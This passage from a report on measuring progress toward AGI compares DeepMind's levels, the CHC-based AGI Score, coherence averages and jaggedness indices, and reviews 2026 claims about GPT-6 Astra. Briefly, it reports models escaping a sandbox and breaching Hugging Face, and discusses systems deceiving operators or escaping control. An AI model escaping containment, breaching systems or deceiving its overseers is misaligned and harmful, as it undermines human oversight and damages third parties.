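| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
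| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI acts fully on its own | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

At the Consultant level of autonomy, an Expert narrow system and an Emerging general one support the same kind of use. Someone who wants help with a program could use a specialised code generator or a general chatbot rated two performance levels lower. Morris and colleagues explain this by noting that an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks. If so, the chatbot is useful because of how well it performs the task at hand, which the Emerging label doesn't measure. Breadth matters more directly at higher levels of autonomy. A system that works as a collaborator or agent may need to understand the people it works with and recognise when to consult them,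 and the Agent row includes no narrow systems.

Morris and colleagues discuss risk mostly by moving up the levels of the General column. At Emerging and Competent AGI, they expect the dangers to come mainly from human actions, such as misuse. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace workers across many industries. Most of the concerns about human extinction arise at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Rapid progress through the levels is itself a danger, because regulation and diplomacy might not keep up, and the first country to reach ASI might gain a large military advantage.

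This account puts all narrow systems, from SHRDLU to AlphaFold, in a single entry regardless of performance level, again with risks that come mainly from people. But a program that outdid every human at breaking into networks would presumably be more dangerous than one at the level of a novice. Morris and colleagues touch on the problem when they warn that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A single general level can't show the order in which a system gained its skills. They lean towards testing for dangerous skills, and suggest tying such tests to company safety thresholds like Anthropic's.

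Events in 2026 also fit the account badly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions a July disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If those models were below Expert AGI, problems caused partly by the systems' own behaviour appeared at a lower level than the scheme suggests. However, people had set up the tests, and Morris and colleagues had only said where risks were likely to come from.

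### Which tasks, and how many of them?

Morris and colleagues don't provide a list of tasks. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding, with input from many organisations and disciplines, and Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to fill the gap with a taxonomy of cognitive abilities. They also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass. If the required share is $p$, a system's general level is

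$$L(p) = \max\left\{\ell : \frac{\text{number of tasks at level } \ell \text{ or above}}{\text{number of tasks}} \ge p\right\}$$

A modest change in $p$, the share of tasks on which a system must reach a level to be rated at that level, can move the same system across three levels. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks and is Superhuman at two, Exceptional at one, Expert at three, Competent at one and Emerging at three. It is Expert or better at six tasks and Competent or better at seven. It is therefore an Expert AGI if $p$ is 60%, a Competent AGI if $p$ is 70%, and only an Emerging AGI if $p$ is 80% or more.

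The paper supports more than one threshold for generality. Its taxonomy refers to performance over "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues later say that a system can be assumed to have a given level of generality if it passes the majority of the benchmark at that level. Yet they also expect the share eventually required to be very high, though probably short of 100%. Elsewhere they say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. This last test comes close to requiring a high minimum score on every task, and the invented system above would fail it if its three weak tasks were ordinary ones.

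Counting tasks also raises the problem of weights again. If someone splits each of the three weak tasks into three smaller ones, the system is Competent or better at only seven of 16 tasks, or 44%. Its rating then drops to Emerging even if the threshold is only a simple majority, although its abilities have not changed.

The choice of comparison group matters as much. An average accountant is about as good as other accountants at accounting, but far worse than the median chess player at chess or the median translator at translation. Unless the list is limited to skills that nearly everyone has, a typical person would fall short of Competent AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, equates AGI with the Competent level but describes it as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, or roughly the intelligence of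 one person. This description omits the word "skilled", which could make the level much easier to reach.

The human baseline also changes, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people become more capable as their technology improves. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, they think the fairest comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids. By that logic, a programmer in the comparison group might have an AI assistant, and each better assistant would make the Competent level harder to reach.

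### Only two values for generality

The table has five performance levels above zero but only two values for generality, Narrow and General. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is Narrow. Morris and colleagues would also put a fully self-driving car in that column, even though it has to recognise pedestrians, plan routes and follow traffic law. Because the table has no level of generality between playing a single game and doing a wide range of mental work, it is close to being two separate performance scales, one for narrow systems and one for general ones.

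Developers can still use the grid to describe different routes to the same place, which a single scale doesn't allow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI*, for example, marks out a path through its cells from Emerging to Expert AGI. But that paper also uses a middle category, broad AI, and describes the exact stage of current language models as hard to determine. Genewein and colleagues instead use more or less the General column alone. They treat AGI and ASI as regions on a continuum of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and raise the standard at the top from outperforming every individual to outperforming large groups of experts.

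Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five steps above zero and place four systems on them:

| Generality | What the system can do | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
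| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

This separates the car from the Go program, which the 2023 table could not do. It works less well for chatbots, because G.3 covers everything from a few domains to almost half of them. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated G.3, although Claude could also operate a computer. The two models differ on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three other scales, which cover autonomy, goal complexity and power to affect the world.

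The four scales fix the generality axis of the 2023 table but drop its performance axis, and none of them measures performance directly. AlphaGo scores low on generality and on its effect on the world because it acts only on a Go board, and no number in its profile reflects that it plays at the 99th percentile or above. The definitions also use words like "mastery" without saying how good a master has to be.

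A simpler fix would be to report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. The invented system with ten tasks is at least Emerging on 100% of them, Competent on 70%, Expert on 60%, Exceptional on 30% and Superhuman on 20%. These figures show its breadth at every level without requiring a cutoff between narrow and general. Morris and colleagues recommend something close to this, that developers publish each model's mixture of levels, but their table reduces the mixture to one cell.

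### How the scheme compares with other definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks how well different definitions could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. He scores each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, takes a clear position on autonomy, specifies the comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

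Google DeepMind's levels score high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other three criteria. They are the only definition that scores high on autonomy, because they include it as a separate, graded dimension. The ten-domain *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns, score high on testability, breadth and the comparison group. OpenAI's charter scores partial on all five criteria. The loose claim that AGI is whatever outperforms people at many tasks scores lowest, with one partial and four lows.

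The high score for breadth looks generous. Aguilera Briones' own rule requires either a set of domains fixed in advance or a test of transfer to unfamiliar conditions. Morris and colleagues call for both without specifying either. OpenAI's charter gets only a partial score for breadth because whoever applies it has to choose the occupations, and whoever applies the levels has to choose the tasks in much the same way. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and says other raters still need to test the method.

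He also records who controls each definition, but does not score it. Google DeepMind wrote the levels, and the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to the company. He does not take this as evidence of bias, but a company that builds the systems being classified has an interest in how the levels are defined.

### Is a 2026 system Competent AGI?

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

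Few people have applied the 2023 table to recent systems. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd applies it to the models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that they are Emerging but not yet Competent. He rates them superhuman at reading and recall, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at questions with known answers. But he finds them worse than almost everyone at running projects longer than a couple of days, navigating by sight, and dealing with people trying to cheat them. They also learn little from experience beyond about a week of context and judge their own confidence poorly. These last two weaknesses count heavily because the General column includes metacognitive tasks.

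Todd cites the 2025 revision of the levels in support, but its General column still lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, so it is weak evidence about newer models. More recently, Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, call current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI.

Later results have weakened some of Todd's objections. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and goals. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is direct evidence that Astra can learn new skills, at least within one run, and do so better than the median tester. Long projects also seem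 more achievable. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

Choosing between Astra's two scores raises the same problem as rating DALL-E 2. The 99.9% score is the right one for measuring potential, but the lower score may be more realistic if a typical deployment lacks the better set-up.

The advisory firm Forrester calls Astra "competent" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but it defines the word differently from Google DeepMind. Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and sets no percentile. On Google DeepMind's table, ability in one domain could be Competent Narrow AI. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends, and that it does not adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague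 would. The forum post *AGI is Here* argues that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are AGI partly because they can "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks, a standard that requires generality but little performance. Morris and colleagues had already rejected that argument when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made it.

Astra's other test results don't settle its level. AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. These scores are shares of problems solved, not percentiles of skilled adults. Solving 10% of the FrontierMath problems might be exceptional for a mathematician, while completing 80% of the OSWorld tasks might be ordinary for an office worker. Placing Astra in the table would require giving the same tasks to suitable people. The rating also has to concern one system, so Astra can't be credited with OpenAI's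 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came from a more capable internal model. Astra formalised and checked that proof.

Sceptics point to Astra's weakest abilities. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, that he was confident someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, so he evidently does not think it is here.

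Walsh's prediction and the claims for Astra could both be right, because each fits a different sentence in the 2023 paper. Astra probably isn't Competent AGI if failing a few ordinary tasks that people can do is enough to disqualify it. It may well qualify if it only has to match the median skilled adult on more than half of a list of desk-based tasks that take hours. On readings between these two, Astra's level depends on how much weight long-term learning and other lasting weaknesses have in the list.

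On Todd's stricter reading, Claude Opus 4.6 belongs in the same cell as the ChatGPT of 2023, which struggled with mathematics that later models solve easily. The rule that makes the general level hard to inflate also makes it slow to reflect progress, since a system can go from Emerging to Superhuman on a large minority of tasks without its general level rising.

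## The AGI Score of 2025: breadth and depth combined in a percentage

Google DeepMind's levels do not specify which tasks a general system must perform. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published a list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency". These terms correspond to generality and performance, which the paper's test combines into one percentage, the AGI Score. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

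### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis, the method that also yields *g*. CHC sorts mental abilities into three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow skills, such as memorising arbitrary pairs or finding the rule behind a pattern. When the same people tend to do well on several narrow skills, those skills form a broad ability. The middle layer has about 16 of these broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, and *g* is at the top. Almost all major IQ tests given one-on-one now follow this structure.

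Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of the score, and split each 10% among narrower skills. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure only mental abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Popular culture and current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nowhere |
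| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Finding rules behind patterns, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds, most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Hallucinations, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning, mazes, harder images and video |
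| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model scored any points for long-term storage, which includes remembering the name of someone met yesterday or the plot of a film watched last weekend.

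Some abilities scored zero despite partial success. Both models got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Yet *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on a little over 30% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that rewards a model for admitting ignorance. Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. He and Laura Hiscott add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less, so a Claude model might have earned points here.

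The definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, but it also lets two graders give the same model different scores.

### Capability contortions

A system can sometimes use a strength to make up for a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model that can't remember yesterday's work on a program can reread the whole program today, along with notes on what it did. This looks like long-term memory, but it takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

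Search tools can likewise mask unreliable recall. A model that looks facts up is less likely to invent them, but it may still do so, and the tool does not give it a memory of its own experience. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes legal research products that vendors advertised as hallucination-free because they retrieved real documents. Researchers who tested the products found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

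Whether a contortion should count against a system depends on what the score is for. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a workaround that always worked would be as good as the real ability. The case against contortions is that they don't always work. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds describes a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems a day later. A single test today would record only the 70%. Reynolds therefore proposes retesting models after a delay and checking whether, without notes or the old conversation, they still know what they were taught in an earlier session.

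### No published score for the models of 2026

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. The newer GPT-6 Astra would probably get some, given its results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games.

Vision has improved but still seems weak. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

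Storage matters most for the total score. Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends. If it therefore scores zero for storage, its total can't exceed 90%.

### What the total leaves out

A system that was mediocre at everything, scoring 57% on each ability, would have the same AGI Score as GPT-5, which matches a well-educated adult at mathematics but retains nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can hide such differences, and warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

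The score also gives no credit for performance above the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets 10% for mathematics, and a system that proved famous open conjectures would get 10% too. This cap limits how much a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another, so a system can score 100% only by reaching that level in all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones uses this requirement to argue against the popular claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. That claim has the same comparison with a well-educated adult as the definition, but with "many tasks" in place of "all ten abilities".

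Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and say other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, and suggests starting from how closely each ability tracks *g* in people, with some adjustment for which abilities others depend on. An illustrative set of such weights is 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

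Applying these weights to the published results raises GPT-4's score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%. Reynolds's main complaint was that equal weights are too lenient on a system that can't store anything, but the new weights are even more lenient, because they reduce the penalty for having no storage from 10 points to 7.

The score also depends on the number of categories. Reynolds describes storage and retrieval as a single broad ability in CHC. If the AGI Score had merged them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

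No choice of weights solves the amnesia problem neatly, because failing completely at one ability lowers a weighted average only by that ability's weight. Capping a system without storage at 50% would require giving storage half of the total weight, leaving the other nine abilities to share the rest.

### Averages that punish weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the equal weights and changes the kind of average. The formula is the generalised mean:

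$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

where:

- $n$ is the number of abilities, here ten.
- $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the system's scores on those abilities, written here as fractions between 0 and 1. Fourati replaces any score of zero with a tiny number, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, so that the formula still works.
- $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The lower it is, the more the weak scores count.

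At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. At $p = 0$ the formula above would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, replaces it. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score.

In a hypothetical comparison, an uneven system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth, and an even system scores 0.5 on all ten.

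| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The uneven system is well ahead on the arithmetic mean, ties on the harmonic mean, and loses under any stricter rule. Which rule to use depends on what the systems are for. The uneven system is more useful if most jobs need only one or two abilities, because it does well at nearly all of those jobs, but if every job needs all ten, its one weakness could make it fail at every job.

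Fourati avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". This coherence score penalizes most unevenness only mildly. It gives the uneven system 0.70 and the even system 0.50. If the uneven system's weakest score fell to 0.01, the system would still get about 0.51. The penalty becomes severe only when an ability is almost completely missing, as storage was in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

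Fourati's results for the two models use an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| $p = -0.5$ | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is a poor measure of its abilities because it depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. GPT-5 scored zero on storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. If $\varepsilon$ were a thousand times smaller, the result would be 8%. If GPT-5 had scored just 1% on storage, it would be 39%. The coherence score of 24% depends less on $\varepsilon$ and would still be about 22% without it.

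Fourati offers two comparisons as support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. The scores also differ widely elsewhere in the paper, where Fourati applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67% there, but it solved only 31% of ARC-AGI-2.

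On those 17 benchmarks, the choice of average can also reverse the order of real models. From the published results, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a clearly lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8), mainly because it scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Without that benchmark, its harmonic mean would be about 28. Most people would also fail those problems, so the harmonic mean penalizes GPT-5.1 for the difficulty of the test rather than for a gap in its abilities. The AGI Score is less prone to this error because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard for every ability.

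The case for stricter averages rests on the idea that a mind, like an engine, is only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues use the engine comparison, even though their score is a plain sum. Fourati also points out that human abilities tend to rise and fall together, but a correlation doesn't show that one ability depends on another. GPT-5's results count against a general rule that the weakest ability limits all the others, since the model got full marks for mathematics with no long-term storage. A missing ability limits the tasks that need it but may not affect others.

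Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's score for hearing then drops from 60% to almost zero because it failed on speech sounds, rhythm and music, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. Under this method, a person with no sense of rhythm would also score almost zero for hearing, even if they understood speech perfectly.

Under any of these averaging rules, a system scores 100% only if it scores 100% on every ability, so the choice of rule affects how far away AGI seems but not what counts as AGI.

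### Applying a theory of human differences to machines

CHC groups skills because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Machines need not follow this pattern. GPT-5 scores nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storing new memories. A person who could never store memories could not have learned any history or science, but GPT-5 acquired its knowledge during training and lost the ability to learn when training ended.

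A test can also measure different abilities in people and machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test, shows a grid of shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Nearly everyone can see the shapes, so differences in people's scores mostly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures. When the same problems were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people, so the picture version largely tested how well they could perceive the shapes.

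The ten abilities are less separate than they appear in the table. GPT-5 lost six points on visual processing, three on visual working memory and two on finding rules behind patterns, a loss that Khoja and Hiscott also attribute mainly to vision. Trouble with images may therefore account for about 11 of the lost points, more than the 10 allotted to visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities depend on one another and say that many of their tasks test several at once.

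They defend CHC on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and that no other model of human abilities has as much evidence behind it. They also argue that testing narrow skills directly makes it harder for a system to rely on workarounds. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly takes its own ten faculties from cognitive science. CHC's main outline is also older than language models, so nobody picked the abilities to make a particular product look good or bad.

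This is a good defence of the list. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, a list of what adults can do is a sensible place to start, whether or not those abilities are correlated in machines. The defence works less well for weights like Reynolds's, which depend on how strongly each ability tracks *g* among people. Reynolds admits that these are only correlations, since nobody can ethically damage people's working memory to see what else gets worse. Researchers could run such experiments on AI systems, and Reynolds proposes updating the weights once they have.

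The defence also doesn't justify the usual practice of inferring an ability from a test score. When a person repeats a list of numbers backwards, psychologists can infer something about how well that person will follow a complicated conversation, because they have studied both in many people. A model's success may have a narrower explanation. In Reynolds's example, a model that answers legal questions correctly may be using general legal reasoning or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources, and more questions of the same kind may not show which. Evaluators would have to try the model on a different kind of legal work, such as finding current law and writing a memo that cites it.

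## Google DeepMind's capability profiles and jaggedness index, 2026

Google DeepMind's 2023 table puts each system in a single cell, however uneven its abilities. In early 2026 the company's researchers published two papers that instead give a system a separate score for each ability, which together form a capability profile. In January, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of how uneven a profile is. In March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* set out which abilities to test and which people to compare a system with. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the 2023 work, co-wrote both papers.

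The January paper also changes what the old levels mean. In 2023, a system's level was the one it reached on most tasks. Morris and colleagues now describe the level as a floor of general ability, with spikes of greater ability above it. They give a formula for the unevenness but not for the floor.

### Which abilities to list

A profile can list cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists' theories usually group these abilities into ten to twenty broad categories, enough to reveal a spike and few enough to fit on the summary sheet that developers publish with a model. However, a list of human abilities may omit things that only machines can do. Researchers also have not yet shown that a model with a high score for an ability such as reasoning will do well at practical work that seems to need it.

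Practical skills, such as writing or coding, are easier for customers to understand, and many existing benchmarks already test them. But lists of these skills can be long. The US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's has about 14,000 skills. Any shorter selection is partly arbitrary and may go out of date as AI changes schools and jobs.

Morris and colleagues also consider starting from what people use AI for. This might suit policymakers who want to follow AI's economic effects, but records of use always lag behind what systems can do, and the value of a task varies with time and place.

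### From a profile to an index

To compare scores on different tests, Morris and colleagues convert each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They then cap it:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

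where:

- $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$.
- $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores on that task.
- $C$ is the cap, for example 3.
- $N$ is the number of tasks.
- $\bar{z}'$ is the mean of the capped scores.

The cap stops one superhuman result from outweighing the rest. It also gives a finite score for tasks that no person can do. People's scores on those tasks don't vary, so the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Morris and colleagues admit that any cap is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which are 2.3 and 3.1 standard deviations above average.

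An index of 0 means that the system is equally far from the human average on every task, so a system that is equally bad at all of them also scores 0.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had warned against judging generality by how much scores vary across tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. Subtracting the human average partly solves this problem, because a system no longer looks uneven just for failing tasks that most people also fail. But the index still measures difficulty by how well people do, so a calculator looks very jagged.

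### Gemini on two tasks

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, who average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Mean z-score | Index |
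|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model has the higher mean and the lower index, so by this measure Gemini became more capable and less jagged.

Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and two tasks can't show much about a model's overall capability profile. The tasks don't cover memory, planning or social skill, and a third test could raise or lower the index.

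The exam's maximum score may also account for part of the smoothing. Gemini's visual reasoning improved by 1.49 standard deviations. To keep the index at 1.50, its mathematics score would have had to rise by the same amount, to more than 18 out of 15. The drop in the index therefore doesn't show that the model's underlying mathematical ability grew more slowly than its visual reasoning. Even perfect scores on both tests would give an index of 0.47, because full marks equal 2.50 standard deviations on one test and 1.57 on the other.

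The two human averages come from different groups. Morris and colleagues treat the students who took AIME as experts but compare the models' visual reasoning with that of people in general. If ordinary adults took AIME, most would probably score close to zero, and both models could reach the cap of 3. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though neither model had changed.

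It is also hard to say whether 0.91 is high, since individual people are uneven too. If people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed and uncorrelated, about one person in five would have an index of 0.91 or more. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in fourteen would. Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people, so an index of 0 describes an evenness that few individuals have.

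### Spikes, gaps and the cap

These invented systems have ten abilities each, and the cap is 3:

| System | z-scores before the cap | Mean after the cap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spike | Nine at 0, one at 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| One gap | Nine at 0, one at −3 | −0.3 | 0.90 |
| Weak at everything | Ten at −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Strong at everything, extreme at hacking | Nine at 3, one at 10 | 3 | 0 |

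The first two systems have the same index, although one has an extraordinary skill and the other an extraordinary weakness. The last system counts as perfectly smooth because the cap removes most of its lead in hacking. This is a serious fault for safety, since the cap discards information about the spikes that might be most dangerous.

Morris and colleagues say that a single number loses detail and recommend using it together with the full profile. In their example, one model might be very persuasive but careless with facts, while another is good at hacking and easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The two could have the same index but need quite different precautions.

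The index measures only unevenness between tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness found in earlier research. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a benchmark, extra reasoning can lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems get more complex. Users may see a different pattern of unevenness if they can't write prompts that bring out a model's best work. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the unevenness users experience with that on benchmarks, since a large difference could mean the interface is poor or the benchmarks are unrealistic.

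### Untested ideas about danger

Morris and colleagues also hypothesize several ways the shape of a system's capability profile could affect how dangerous it is, but they don't test any of them.

One hypothesis is that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely. Planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, and a complex cyberattack also takes coding, so a system that is decent at everything may be closer to managing either. Companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on high ability in particular areas, such as hacking or weapons. Morris and colleagues would also track the floor, as an earlier warning. Floors and spikes rising together would be only weak evidence that higher floors cause spikes, because bigger training runs could raise both.

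Morris and colleagues also suggest that people may be more likely to lose control of a smooth system than a jagged one. A system with large gaps in its abilities needs people to fill them, and those people have a chance to notice what it is doing. But jaggedness may make accidents and misuse more likely, which they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense might carry out a badly worded order without foreseeing the damage.

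Tracking only a system's weakest abilities could miss important gains in its strongest ones. An unexpected jump in the ability to find software flaws, for example, could expose banks and power grids before their defences improved. A jump in coding ability might speed up AI research, even if the system were still poor at coming up with research ideas.

Morris and colleagues think a system's weakest abilities limit the effects of its spikes. A system still at the Emerging level overall is less likely to have large effects on society, even if it is very good at mathematics, because large effects probably require some memory or planning. They leave open whether a Competent system with certain spikes could bring risks that the 2023 scheme expected only at higher levels.

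These hypotheses make changes in the index hard to interpret. The paper suggests that large changes may be an early sign of safety problems. But a large fall could mean either that a system had gained the skills it lacked for carrying out long plans or that a new version had lost a dangerous spike, and only the profile would show which.

### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes the cognitive approach and divides the mind into ten "faculties". The last two in the table combine several of the others.

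| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing, hearing, taking in text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer commands |
| Attention | Keeping to a task, ignoring distractions, noticing changes |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from practice or from watching others |
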